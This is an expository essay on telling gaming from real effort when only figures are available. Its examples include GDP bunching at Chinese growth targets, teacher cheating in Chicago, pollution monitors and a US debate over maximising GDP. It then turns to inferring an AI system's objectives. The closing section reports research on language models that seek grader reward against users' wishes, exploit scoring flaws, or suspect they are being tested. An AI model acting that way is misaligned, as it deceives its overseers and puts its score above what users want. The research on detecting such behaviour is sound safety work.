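Sometimes no independent measure exists, and the only evidence is in the reported figures. If officials care about reaching a threshold, the figures may show bunching, where an unusual number of results land just on the rewarded side of the threshold, with a gap just on the other side.

Accounting researchers had used bunching to catch companies that nudged their profits past a threshold. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *GDP Management to Meet or Beat Growth Targets*, applied the same test to the growth targets of Chinese provinces and prefectures. For every place and year from 2002 to 2015, they subtracted the target from the growth the government later reported. They sorted the differences into narrow bands and compared the band just below zero with the band starting at zero.

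The test assumes that without the target, the number of results would change smoothly from one band to the next. If a mayor sets a target of 8% in January, nothing in the city's economy makes 8.0% growth much more common than 7.9%. But 171 prefecture results met the target or narrowly beat it, while 36 narrowly missed it, a ratio of almost five to one. Among provinces it was 39 to 11, or about 3.5 to one.

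Chance is very unlikely to explain these figures. If a province near its target were equally likely to land on either side, a split at least as favourable as 39 to 11 would happen about once in 22,000 tries, and the prefecture figures are more extreme. Most places beat their targets, so the higher band would naturally be somewhat fuller, but a smooth curve would have to be implausibly steep to give five times as many results in one band as in the next. If the two prefecture bands would otherwise have been equal, about 67 results moved from the lower band to the higher one.

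Rounding can add a little bunching, since a city that grew by 7.96% may honestly report 8.0%. Real effort is a more serious alternative explanation. Lyu and colleagues point out that officials who work hard all year will raise every result, which moves the whole distribution upwards without creating a jump at the target. But effort aimed at the target could still create one, as when a mayor sees in October that growth is heading for 7.8% and starts a building project to get it to 8%.

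To separate real growth from figures managed on paper, Lyu and colleagues predicted each place's growth from changes in its electricity use, freight and bank loans. They treated the predicted part as real and the remainder as manipulated. The jump at the target was clear in the remainder, and there was some sign of one in the predicted part too, so officials seem to have both raised real activity and managed the figures. But the remainder includes some real growth that uses little electricity or freight, such as extra spending on services, which a mayor could also raise quickly. Chen's comparison of firms suggests that most of the extra output was real.

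Bunching was stronger where governors had served longer or lacked connections to higher officials, and where local governments had more money to spend. Lyu and colleagues argue that governors without connections depend more on their economic record. These patterns make it less likely that the bunching is an accident of arithmetic, but they are as consistent with real last-minute building as with false reports.

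A bunching test shows roughly how many places cared about the threshold, but not how much they exaggerated overall. A city at 7.9% needs to add only a tenth of a point to reach 8.0%. If every city added 2 points to its growth regardless of the target, the figures would be much further from the truth, but the distribution would have no gap. So Wang and colleagues' 2.3 points and Lyu and colleagues' ratio of five to one neither contradict nor confirm each other.

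### Meeting a target, maximising and falsifying

Suppose 600 cities each have a growth target of 8%, and their growth rates would normally be spread evenly from 5% to 11%. That puts 100 cities in each one-point band.

If officials only want to meet the target, those who expect to fall less than a point short will do whatever is needed to reach 8%, and the rest will change nothing. A list of the results will then show no cities between 7% and 8%, and 200 between 8% and 9%, twice as many as there would otherwise be.

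If officials want as much growth as possible, they have no reason to stop at 8%. Suppose each city adds one percentage point of genuine growth. Growth is now spread evenly from 6% to 12%, with 100 cities in every band and no gap. Electricity use and night light rise along with GDP. An analyst who doesn't know what growth would have been without the pressure can't tell these cities from lucky ones.

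If officials instead add the extra point on paper, reported growth has exactly the same distribution as for the maximisers. But electricity, freight and light still match growth of 5% to 11%, so the old relation between GDP and these physical indicators no longer holds.

Officials who falsify figures just enough to meet a target leave both traces, so it helps to test for each separately. Bunching is evidence that somebody cares about the threshold, and a mismatch with physical indicators is evidence that the reported activity didn't take place. The absence of a gap near the threshold doesn't rule out gaming, since neither the maximisers nor the officials who inflate every figure leave one.

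Real effort near a deadline should preserve the link between reported growth and physical activity, but it may change the timing of that activity. If a city finishes in December what it would otherwise have built in February, its growth rises in one year at the expense of the next. Monthly figures for electricity or cement would then show a rush before the deadline and a lull after it, neither of which would appear if the city had made up the growth.

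### Wrong answers that match

Some figures come with enough detail to identify individual offenders. Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers in Chicago's public schools who had changed pupils' answers or given pupils the answers during a test. A teacher who did this would probably leave two traces. The class's test scores would rise sharply that year and lose much of the gain the next, when the pupils had a different teacher. The answer sheets would also contain strange patterns, such as many pupils giving the same string of answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

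Each trace has innocent explanations. A class may have had a lucky day, or a teacher may have covered one topic especially well, so everyone got the same questions right. But in honest classrooms, an odd pattern of answers shouldn't make a large temporary gain much more likely. Suppose 5% of classrooms show each trace and the two are unrelated. Out of 10,000 classrooms, about 25 will show both by chance. If 125 do, roughly 100 need another explanation.

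Jacob and Levitt combined the two traces and estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the incentives increased. The estimate is a minimum because the method misses careful cheats, such as a teacher who changes a few scattered answers on each sheet.

Chicago's school authorities later let Jacob and Levitt check their method by retesting selected classrooms under supervision. Scores fell sharply in classrooms the method had flagged, but much less in classrooms that had made large gains without suspicious answers, apparently through good teaching. The second group makes the check convincing, because some fall is normal after any unusually high score.

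### Clean water just upstream

A threshold can also be a physical location. China measures river pollution at fixed stations, which can detect only what enters the water upstream of them. Officials whose careers depend on the readings therefore have much more reason to be strict with a factory just upstream of a station than with one just downstream.

In *Watering Down Environmental Regulation in China* (2020), Guojun He, Shaoda Wang and Bing Zhang compared polluting firms just upstream and just downstream of monitoring stations. The upstream firms emitted over 57% less of the main pollutant studied, but their productivity was more than 24% lower, presumably because cleaning up was expensive. Firms a short distance apart on the same river should otherwise be fairly similar, so a sudden difference at the station suggests that the regulators caused it.

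The difference in productivity might still be due to geography, for instance if the government had tended to put its stations just above industrial towns. He and colleagues found two good reasons to doubt this. Firms in industries that don't pollute showed no such difference, and among polluting firms it appeared only after the government had explicitly linked promotion to the water readings. A difference caused by geography would have existed earlier and would probably have affected other firms as well.

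This can happen without anyone falsifying a reading, because the water at the station really was cleaner. Checking the instruments would reveal nothing wrong. The neglect shows up only in stretches of river that the readings don't cover.

Each of the other traces in this section also has at least one innocent explanation, and telling it apart from gaming usually requires extra data.

| Trace | Data needed | Innocent explanations | Check that separates them |
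|---|---|---|---|
| Reported growth outruns night light | GDP and light over many years, for places with different incentives | A different mix of industries; errors in the light data | See whether the gap grows when exaggeration pays more and vanishes where outsiders keep their own records |
| High-stakes scores rise faster than low-stakes scores | Gains on both tests for similar pupils | Different topics; a change in effort on the test that doesn't count | Compare topics that both tests cover, using unfamiliar questions |
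| Good results only under test conditions | The same car or system, measured during the official test and outside it | Harder conditions outside; a fault | Keep the conditions the same and remove the signs of a test; inspect the software |
| Bunching just above a target | Individual results, and targets set in advance | Rounding; real effort near the deadline | Look at physical indicators month by month; see whether the bunch moves when the target does |
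| A large gain that fades, with matching answers | Each pupil's answers over several years | Luck; one topic taught very well | Retest under supervision, alongside classes that gained as much without odd answers |
| A sudden change at the edge of what a monitor covers | Exact locations of firms and monitors | Geography; different kinds of firm | Look at firms that don't pollute, and at the years before the readings affected careers |

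## What would a government that maximised GDP do, and does any do it?

Chinese mayors have growth targets that affect their careers, so some understandably chase the GDP figure. American politicians have no such targets, but critics accuse them of pursuing GDP too. One way to test this is to work out what a government that cared only about GDP would do, and see whether the American government does it.

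Comparing a government's choices with those of a GDP maximiser helps reveal its aims only where other kinds of government would choose differently. Almost any government would build ports and train engineers, so these choices reveal little. A useful test has to distinguish a pure GDP maximiser from at least three other kinds of government: one that trades GDP off against several other goals, one that gives organised interests what they want, and one that has several goals but gives GDP more weight than it deserves.

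### The dispute over Vance's book

In June 2026 the American vice president, JD Vance, published *Communion*, a memoir of his return to Christianity. According to the Washington Examiner's *New JD Vance book praises Trump's 'rebellion' against GOP donors* (2026), he argues in a chapter called "A Dismal Science" that economics has filled the gap that the decline of Christianity left in public morality. Noahpinion's *JD Vance's crusade against GDP is wrong and bad*, a critical post by the economics writer Noah Smith, quotes the chapter at length. Vance points out that GDP doesn't rise when he goes home to cook for his children, but it does rise if he works until midnight and pays a stranger to look after them. "We use that GDP as a yardstick for our broader society," he writes, which he says lets economists call the American Dream healthy while suicide and addiction soar.

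*JD Vance's Feared “Cult of Growth” Has Never Run America* (Bourne, 2026) is a reply to Vance written for the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank. Bourne takes Vance's thesis to be that the government has been preoccupied with maximising GDP at the expense of well-being. He argues that a government that really maximised GDP would have changed almost every area of American policy.

The passages Smith quotes make a weaker claim than that. A government can judge its success by GDP without choosing every policy to raise it. A conservative critic quoted in The Week's *How conservatives are turning against one of their core economic principles* had earlier complained that growth and consumption had become "the central objectives of public policy", but central objectives need not be the only ones. Bourne's evidence is mostly about the stronger claim that governments choose every policy to raise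 GDP.

### What a maximiser would change

Bourne begins with taxes, citing a paper from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which finds that corporate income taxes do the most damage to growth, followed by taxes on personal income, consumption and property. A government that maximised GDP would therefore raise its revenue from a flat consumption tax and taxes on land and buildings. The US federal government relies mainly on personal income tax. A maximiser would also spend far less on transfers such as welfare benefits, and would end most occupational licensing. Licensing covered 5% of workers in 1950 and covers 25% today, a figure Bourne takes from the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm. Scrapping the rules that make public bodies buy American goods would add $22 billion to GDP, according to an economic model from the Centre of Policy Studies in Australia.

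Another of his examples is the Jones Act of 1920, which requires ships carrying goods between American ports to be American-built and American-flagged. OECD's *Local content requirements and their economic effect on shipbuilding* simulated the effects of relaxing it. According to the Cato Institute, GDP would rise by about $19 billion (0.1%) if only the building requirement were repealed and by $64 billion (0.36%) if the whole law were. These are long-run estimates, with no date given for when the gains would arrive. *Theoretical new Jones Act Study generates very large impact numbers* (Hansen, 2019) reports, from the economists who produced the estimates, that they included traffic on inland waterways. Hansen, who writes for a Hawaiian shippers' group, thinks foreign vessels would be unlikely to displace American river barges even after repeal, so the real gain may be a good deal smaller.

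A government that cared only about GDP would repeal the Jones Act if doing so raised GDP by any amount, unless it expected the law to protect output in some future crisis. Coalition for Prosperous America's *How to Solve America's Shipbuilding Crisis* (2025) makes a similar argument for the law, crediting the Jones Act fleet of more than 40,000 vessels with supporting jobs, domestic trade and resilient supply chains. The law's survival is therefore consistent with a government that values security as well as output, and also with one that gives shipbuilders what they ask for.

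The largest number on Bourne's list is for zoning. *Urban Growth and Its Aggregate Implications* (Duranton and Puga, 2023) models what would have happened if seven large American cities with expensive housing had issued many more building permits between 1980 and 2010. New York's metropolitan area would have had 27.6 million people in 2010 instead of 20 million. Output per person across the country would have been 7.95% higher, because people are more productive in these cities. Consumption would have been only 2.16% higher, because more expensive housing, longer commutes and congestion would have absorbed much of the gain.

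Newcomers to the cities would have consumed 6.55% more, while existing New Yorkers, who choose the local rules, would have lost about 0.05%. A national government that cared about either GDP or consumption would want looser zoning, so the rules' survival suggests that existing residents' preferences prevail. Duranton and Puga assume in their model that residents set the rules in their own interest, but they also found support in American data for several predictions that follow from this. The case is weaker evidence about the federal government's aims, because states and localities write zoning rules. At most, it shows that the federal government didn't care enough about GDP to overrule them.

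### Tests that fit the accusation better

Bourne's list has a weakness as an answer to Vance, who objects to choices that raise GDP but make people worse off. Few of Bourne's examples are clearly of that kind. If the Cato Institute is right that repealing the Jones Act would raise GDP and make Americans better off, a government devoted to their well-being would repeal it too. The Act's survival is therefore as much evidence that the government is not devoted to well-being as that it is not maximising GDP.

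The list is also close to what a free-market think tank would recommend anyway. But a government that cared only about GDP would do many things that the Cato Institute would oppose, such as discouraging early retirement and long holidays, pushing both parents of small children into paid work, and building bridges that nobody needs.

American policy on these matters is mixed. In a second reply to Vance for the Cato Institute, Bourne accepts that many childcare subsidies encourage both parents to work, as Vance would predict. But the tax system often discourages this. Married couples usually file jointly, so the second earner's first dollar is taxed at the same rate as the first earner's last. Americans can also draw a public pension from the age of 62. A government that only maximised GDP would have changed both rules long ago. Nearly every rich country also supports large numbers of people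 who will never work again, so the same reasoning rules out pure maximisation there too.

A government that maximised GDP would also have tried to prevent some of the harms that Vance lists. Smith argues that opioid addiction reduces output by far more than painkiller sales add to it, so such a government would have fought it hard. He overstates the point by treating an estimated cost of $700 billion in 2018 as lost GDP, when the estimate includes the value of lives lost. But addiction does lower GDP by keeping people out of work.

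In his second reply, Bourne also objects to inferring a motive from the statistic. Vance deplores a society that has sixteen-year-olds working overnight from Thanksgiving into Black Friday. Bourne answers that a teenager who takes such a shift wants the pay or a different day off, and adds to GDP without anyone intending it. He thinks that American policy since 1980 has favoured individual choice, however inconsistently, and that growth was a by-product. This fourth rival hypothesis predicts much the same deregulation as GDP maximisation does, but the two differ where free choice lowers output. For example, a government that favoured choice would make it easier to work part-time or retire early, while one that maximised GDP would make it harder.

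### Which GDP, and by when?

"Maximise GDP" can mean maximising total GDP or GDP per person. Suppose a country of 100 people who each produce $90,000 a year admits ten immigrants who each produce $40,000. Total GDP rises by 4.4%, while GDP per person falls by 5%, even if nobody's income has gone down. Turning the immigrants away would therefore be consistent with maximising GDP per person but not total GDP.

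The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on the effects of legislation, once found that a president's budget proposals would raise output mostly by changing immigration laws. Congress has rejected several such changes, including the SKILLS Visa Act, a mid-2010s bill to admit more people with scientific and technical skills. Such workers tend to earn more than average, so the bill's failure is evidence that Congress maximises neither total GDP nor GDP per person.

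The time horizon matters even more. The Congressional Budget Office's *Key Methods That CBO Used to Estimate the Macroeconomic Effects* (2026) estimates that, in normal conditions, an extra dollar of demand from a tax cut or spending increase adds $1.15 to output over the first year but only $0.50 over two years, because the effect turns negative in the fourth quarter. Who gets the money also matters. In the agency's model, households that can't borrow or save spend all of any extra income in the year they receive it, and poor households are more likely to be in this position. Households that can borrow and save spend only two cents for each dollar added to their lifetime income.

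A government that wanted the highest possible GDP before an election might send cheques to poor families. If it wanted the highest GDP in thirty years instead, it might cut those payments to encourage work and reduce debt. Bourne's claim that a government maximising GDP would abolish transfers therefore applies only to the long term, and even then the government might keep transfers that make children healthier or better educated.

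Whether a law counts as good for growth can also depend on the time horizon. The Congressional Research Service's *What Effects Did the 2001 to 2003 Tax Cuts Have* reports that the 2003 tax cut was expected to raise GDP by an average of 0.2% to 0.5% for five years and then lower it by 0.1% to 0.2% for the next five. The Congressional Budget Office projects that the 2025 tax and spending law will increase economic activity throughout the following decade. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *CEA’s Fantastical Economic Assumptions* reports that most modellers expected the bill to shrink output over the very long term, though Brookings cites two models in which GDP is still 0.7% or 0.8% higher after 30 years.

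### Counting bills

Bourne also counts 17 bills since 2000 for which the CBO or Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated the effect on GDP. Four passed, including one projected to lower GDP in the long term. Of the 13 that failed, nine were projected to raise GDP, including three that would have liberalised immigration. He concludes that GDP projections have little bearing on whether a bill becomes law.

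If the other three laws were all projected to raise GDP, the count looks like this:

| | Passed | Failed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected to raise GDP | 3 | 9 | 25% |
| Other bills | 1 | 4 | 20% |

A GDP maximiser in full control of Congress would have passed all 12 bills in the top row and none of the five below. The rule "a bill passes if it raises GDP" correctly predicts only seven of the 17 outcomes, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. But Congress rejects most bills, whatever their merits, and nobody thinks one person with a single aim controls it.

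The count supports neither Bourne's conclusion that GDP has little influence nor the opposite conclusion. If four of the 17 bills had been picked at random to pass, a result at least this favourable to the growth-raising bills would occur about two times in three. But even if growth-raising bills were twice as likely to pass as the others, 17 bills would usually be too few to show it.

It isn't clear what counts as a failed bill. Lynch and Gravelle (2023), in *Dynamic Scoring in the Congressional Budget Process*, list 13 bills with published GDP estimates and warn that their list may be incomplete. One, a 2009 bill containing part of that year's economic stimulus package, never became law under its own number, but the package became law. Two others, from 2014 and 2015, would have made the same tax break for business investment permanent, so they are hardly independent tests of what Congress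 wants.

The 17 bills are also far from a random sample. Under a rule that the House of Representatives adopted in 2015 and restored in 2023, a bill gets a GDP estimate if its gross effect on the budget reaches 0.25% of GDP in some year, or if certain committee leaders designate it as major. A reform of zoning or shipping could raise GDP a lot without qualifying, because it hardly affects the budget. A bill's supporters also have more reason to ask for an estimate if they expect the bill to raise growth than if they expect it to slow growth.

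Lynch and Gravelle's account of the procedure is better evidence against maximisation than the count. Official cost estimates normally assume that a bill will leave GDP unchanged. When Congress did require GDP estimates, it used them only for information, not to decide whether a bill complied with its budget rules. A government that maximised GDP would very probably ask how most of its laws would affect GDP.

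The convention is defensible because the estimates are very uncertain. CBO analyses of the president's budget in 2015 and 2016 produced 16 estimates of its effect on GDP, ranging from 0.7% to 2.8%. Supporters of GDP estimates reply that leaving them out biases Congress against policies that promote growth. If they are right, American budget procedure gives GDP too little weight.

### How much does a surviving law prove?

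A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the observation if the first hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose a government with several goals would keep a protectionist law with probability 0.8, because it also cares about jobs and security. A GDP maximiser would keep it with probability only 0.1, perhaps because it lacked the votes for repeal. If the law survives, that is evidence of 8 to 1 (0.8/0.1) for the government with several goals. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should now give the maximiser a one in nine chance, while someone who favoured the maximiser by 4 to 1 should now favour the other hypothesis by 2 to 1.

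A second protectionist law would multiply the ratio by 8 again, to 64 to 1, only if, under each hypothesis, the survival of one law does not change the probability that the other survives. If the same lobby protects both laws, and can block repeal of both whenever it can block repeal of one, the second law was certain to survive once the first had, so the ratio stays at 8 to 1. In a less extreme case, a maximiser that had failed to repeal the first law might keep the second with probability 0.6, and a government with several goals might do so with probability 0.9. The second law then multiplies the ratio by 1.5, to 12 to 1.

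This matters for Bourne's list because several items probably share a cause. The Jones Act and the buy-American rules both protect domestic manufacturers from foreign competition, so they may well have the same defenders. Zoning is defended mainly by homeowners, so it adds more to the case than another law protecting manufacturers would.

Keeping the protectionist law can be strong evidence that a government does not maximise GDP, but almost no help in telling the other kinds of government apart. Suppose a balanced government would keep the law with probability 0.8, one run by organised interests with probability 0.9, and one that gives GDP twice the weight it deserves with probability 0.7. Keeping the law then favours the interest-run government over the balanced one, and the balanced one over the overweighting one, by about 1.1 to 1 in each case. Even if a government kept ten fully independent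 laws of this sort, the evidence would favour the balanced government over the overweighting one by less than 4 to 1.

### Too much weight at the margin

An example shows why overweighting GDP is so hard to detect. Suppose a policy would add $10 billion to GDP, and this gain is worth $10 billion to people, but the policy also does harm that GDP leaves out, such as noise or time away from children. A balanced government adopts the policy if the harm is less than $10 billion. A government that counts GDP double adopts it if the harm is less than $20 billion, and one that only maximises GDP adopts it whatever the harm.

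| Harm that GDP leaves out | Balanced government | GDP counted double | Pure maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Adopts | Adopts | Adopts |
| $15 billion | Rejects | Adopts | Adopts |
| $30 billion | Rejects | Rejects | Adopts |

Only the middle row distinguishes a balanced government from one that overweights GDP. Bourne's example of preserving national parks is probably like the bottom row, because most Americans would think giving up the parks for a little more output was a terrible trade. Refusing such trades is good evidence that a government isn't purely maximising GDP, but it isn't evidence against Vance's weaker claim, since a government that counted GDP double would also keep the parks.

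Trade, which Vance singles out, may belong in the middle row. He asks whether policy should protect domestic industries and jobs or supply cheap consumer goods. Opening an economy to imports usually raises GDP, but can badly damage the towns that lose factories. Whether America's trade agreements did more harm than good depends on how much that damage matters, which is exactly what the two sides disagree about. (The record is mixed here as well. In 2017 the United States abandoned the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that its own trade commission had expected to add $42.7 billion to GDP over 15 years.)

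Better evidence would come from cases where the GDP figure changes without any change in people's lives. Suppose a sampling error makes the first estimate of quarterly growth half a point too low, while employment, wages and tax receipts look normal. A government concerned with living standards has little reason to act. If it rushes to start building projects anyway, as Chinese regions do when they miss a target, it is probably responding to the figure rather than to living standards.

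Changes in the definition of GDP allow a similar test. In 2013 American statisticians began to count spending on research and development as investment, which raised measured GDP without any change in economic activity. If subsidies for research then grew faster than subsidies for staff training, which statisticians still don't count as investment, that would suggest that politicians were responding to the measure. Other countries made the same change in different years, so a researcher could check whether the shift in subsidies followed the new definition in each country or reflected worldwide enthusiasm for research.

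A researcher could use safety rules to estimate roughly how much weight a government gives GDP. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people would together give up $10 million of income to prevent one death. An agency that repeatedly rejected rules that would reduce GDP by $6 million per life saved would be giving GDP at least 1.7 times the weight that people give it. An agency controlled by the industries it regulates would reject the same rules, so the researcher would also need to look at industries with weak lobbies. If the agency rejected such rules just as often there, lobbying would be a less likely explanation.

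## When can behaviour reveal which objective a system pursues?

Laws are weak evidence about a government's aims when governments with other aims would have passed the same laws. AI developers can usually collect far more observations than political scientists, but extra observations don't help if every candidate objective leads to the same behaviour.

### The button and the lamp

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a training environment where pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. The reward depends only on whether the lamp is on. Training might produce a system that seeks light or one that seeks button presses. Either system will press the button as often as it can. Each press is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio stays at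 1 however many presses we observe.

Training can't separate the two systems either, because it adjusts a system according to its behaviour, and these two behave the same way and earn the same rewards. An observer who saw the reward arrive ten seconds after each press could work out that it came from the lamp. So the developers may know exactly what they rewarded without knowing what the resulting system pursues.

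A system might not pursue any objective. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective that best describes a system's behaviour from any objective the system uses internally to compare possible actions. For example, a bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer had that objective.

A change in the environment can reveal which objective a system pursues. In another of their examples, all the doors in the training mazes are red, so a system that heads for doors behaves just like one that heads for red things. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the two systems go to different places.

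### Many goals fit the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is a method for inferring the reward that would explain a system's behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted in 2000, in one of the first papers on the method, that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every choice then earns the same reward.

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling every reward changes nobody's choices. Most of the rest disappears if the observer can watch a perfectly rational system in enough different environments. But people aren't perfectly rational, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this creates a worse problem. An observer sees only a person's choices, which the paper describes as the product of a reward (what the person wants) and a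 planner (how the person turns wants into choices, including any biases).

Take a resident of Hanoi who cuts off rat tails whenever the city is paying for them and never when it isn't. At least four explanations fit:

| What the resident wants | How the resident chooses |
|---|---|
| Money | Picks the best option |
| To be poor | Picks the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed habit of cutting tails when the city pays |
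| To cut tails when the city pays and not otherwise, for its own sake | Picks the best option |

To find out who was in it for the money by stopping the payments, we have to assume that residents are reasonably good at getting what they want. Otherwise, a resident who stops supplying tails might have wanted to annoy the French, and wrongly believed that tails annoyed them only while the French were paying.

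Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and always behave that way.

Armstrong and Mindermann find that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help identify the objective. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The habit explanation is about as short as any explanation can be, because every explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and this one contains little else. Describing a resident who wants to be poor and chooses badly takes hardly any more code than describing one who wants money and chooses well, because the only change is to reverse the signs of both the planner and the reward.

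They also argue that the explanation most of us would accept for a real person is longer than the habit explanation, because it has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large each one was. This is only a conjecture, which they support by pointing out that people disagree about such things. American and Indian observers, for example, tend to explain the same act differently. Even if the conjecture is wrong, a preference for simplicity can't rule out the mirror image of the right answer.

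This matters a lot to anyone who wants to help, because an assistant who accepted the second explanation would conclude that taking away the resident's savings would help them.

### Which assumptions restore an answer

Many researchers assume that people choose noisily but sensibly, so that better options are more likely. In the usual version, the odds of choosing A over B are

exp(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

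where R is the reward and β is how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose someone chooses A four times out of five, so the odds are 4. Then β × (R(A) − R(B)) must equal log 4, or about 1.39. If β is 1, the person prefers A by 1.39. If β is 2, they prefer it by 0.69, and if β is −1, they actually prefer B by 1.39 and choose badly.

More observations would give a more precise estimate of the 1.39 but would never reveal β. If we assume that β is positive, we can tell which option the person prefers, but we need its value to tell by how much.

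The assumption gives wrong answers when people make the same mistake repeatedly. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day will look like someone who strongly prefers smoking. Researchers can add biases to the planner, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasure, and estimate the bias and the reward together, but this works only if they have thought of the right biases. Armstrong and Mindermann call beliefs about which biases people have "normative assumptions" and point out that people must share many of them, since we often agree about what somebody else wants.

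I think their result is less of an obstacle to detecting pursuit than it first appears. The four explanations of the Hanoi resident's behaviour all predict the same actions in every situation, but a claim about which objective a system pursues predicts what it will do when the proxy no longer serves the goal. An investigator may be able to create such a situation.

### Changing the situation

In the lamp example, an investigator might also suspect that the system seeks a high score, or that it just has a habit of reaching for a certain spot. Three experiments can distinguish all four possibilities if the system knows about each change and pressing the button takes some effort, so that a system with an objective stops when pressing gains it nothing.

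| Change | Seeks presses | Seeks light | Seeks a high score | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the wire to the lamp | Presses | Stops | Stops | Presses |
| Cut the wire and award points for presses instead of light | Presses | Stops | Presses | Presses |
| Move the button across the room | Follows it | Follows it | Follows it | Reaches for the old spot |

Cutting the wire breaks the usual link between the proxy and the goal. Awarding points for presses changes how the developers compute the score, much as a new definition of GDP changes measured GDP without changing anybody's life.

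A system's behaviour depends on what it believes as well as what it seeks. A system that seeks light will keep pressing a disconnected button if it believes the wire is intact, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that it seeks presses. An investigator can therefore sometimes test which objective a system pursues by changing what it believes about the room without changing the room itself.

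### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses experiments like these to define an agent as, roughly, a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent because it would set other prices if its customers were more sensitive to price, whereas a rock that happens to block a pipe is not, since it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe.

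Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter then puts the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, and the mouse has time to learn this, a mouse that seeks cheese will start going left.

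The method requires a list of variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and a way to change how each one depends on the others. The experimenter changes one relationship at a time and records which changes alter how the mouse chooses. Changing either the ice or the location of the cheese alters how it chooses.

The experimenter then separates ends from means by cutting variables off from their consequences. For the lamp, this means cutting the wire from the button. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so position was only a means. The mouse should also stop adapting to the cheese if its own choice no longer affects anything. From these results, the experimenter can draw a diagram showing which variables are decisions, which are goals, and which decisions serve the same goal.

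Kenton and colleagues prove that the diagram is correct if the experimenter can make every relevant change, the agents always respond in the best possible way, and some more technical conditions hold. Real systems will rarely meet these conditions. The method also treats two agents with a shared goal, such as a person and a robot assistant, as one. And if the experimenter leaves the real goal off the list, the method labels whatever leads to it as the goal. An investigator who listed GDP but not votes could mistake a government that raises GDP to win elections for one that values GDP itself.

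Systems that have stopped learning pose a further difficulty. If somebody rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat wouldn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning. An experimenter who retrains the system after every change is testing the training process, and may learn little about the finished system.

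### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for measuring how much a candidate goal helps to predict what a system does. The method requires a record of the system's behaviour, a utility function that scores outcomes according to the candidate goal, and a way to try out other behaviours in the same environment.

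One method finds the most random behaviour that achieves each possible average score. This avoids assuming anything about the system except how successful it is. The method then picks the behaviour that best predicts the system's actual choices, and measures how much better that behaviour predicts them than random guessing does.

Suppose a mouse can see where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so its average log probability for the mouse's actual choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing scores log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

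A high score is evidence that the system has some goal, but it may not identify which. Reversing the sign of the utility function leaves the score unchanged, so a mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19. MacDermott and colleagues note that the score could be made negative in such cases. They also prove that if a system affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, it scores at least as high for the step as for the outcome, when each has its best-fitting utility function. A system that can light a lamp only by pressing a button therefore scores at least as high for the button as for the lamp, even if it seeks only light.

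One experiment shows how the best-scoring goal can be the wrong one. It used the best way to reach a goal region in a small grid with a cliff, and measured how goal-directed that behaviour looked. The real goal scored 37.8 when the region was one square but only 18.9 when it was four, since more behaviours then do well by accident. In the four-square case, a search for the best-fitting goal found one that scored 35.4. The behaviour always led to the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted it better than the real goal did.

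The choice of variables matters here too. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does, like the resident who cuts tails for its own sake. A false goal that predicts behaviour in the situations observed may also fail to predict it in others. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring the score under interventions, which Kenton and colleagues also use in their test, might help to separate real goals from false ones.

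### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published an experiment that changed an AI system's beliefs. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a language model's answers. The model might learn to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards, even when its users or developers want something else. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It differs from reward hacking, because a model can exploit a flaw in the scoring out of narrow habit, without seeking reward, and a reward-seeker behaves well whenever it thinks good behaviour scores well.

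The simplest test would be to tell the model in its instructions what the grader rewards, but a capable model may suspect that it is being tested. In one trial, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it thought graders would reward that.

The researchers therefore trained models further on invented documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated a false claim as true. There were about 4,600 documents for each claim. They described what graders or people preferred but never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the model being trained might simply have copied that behaviour.

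Teaching a model a single claim was not enough to reveal its objective. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured a certain coding style. It concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might do what the grader likes because it assumes that users like the same thing.

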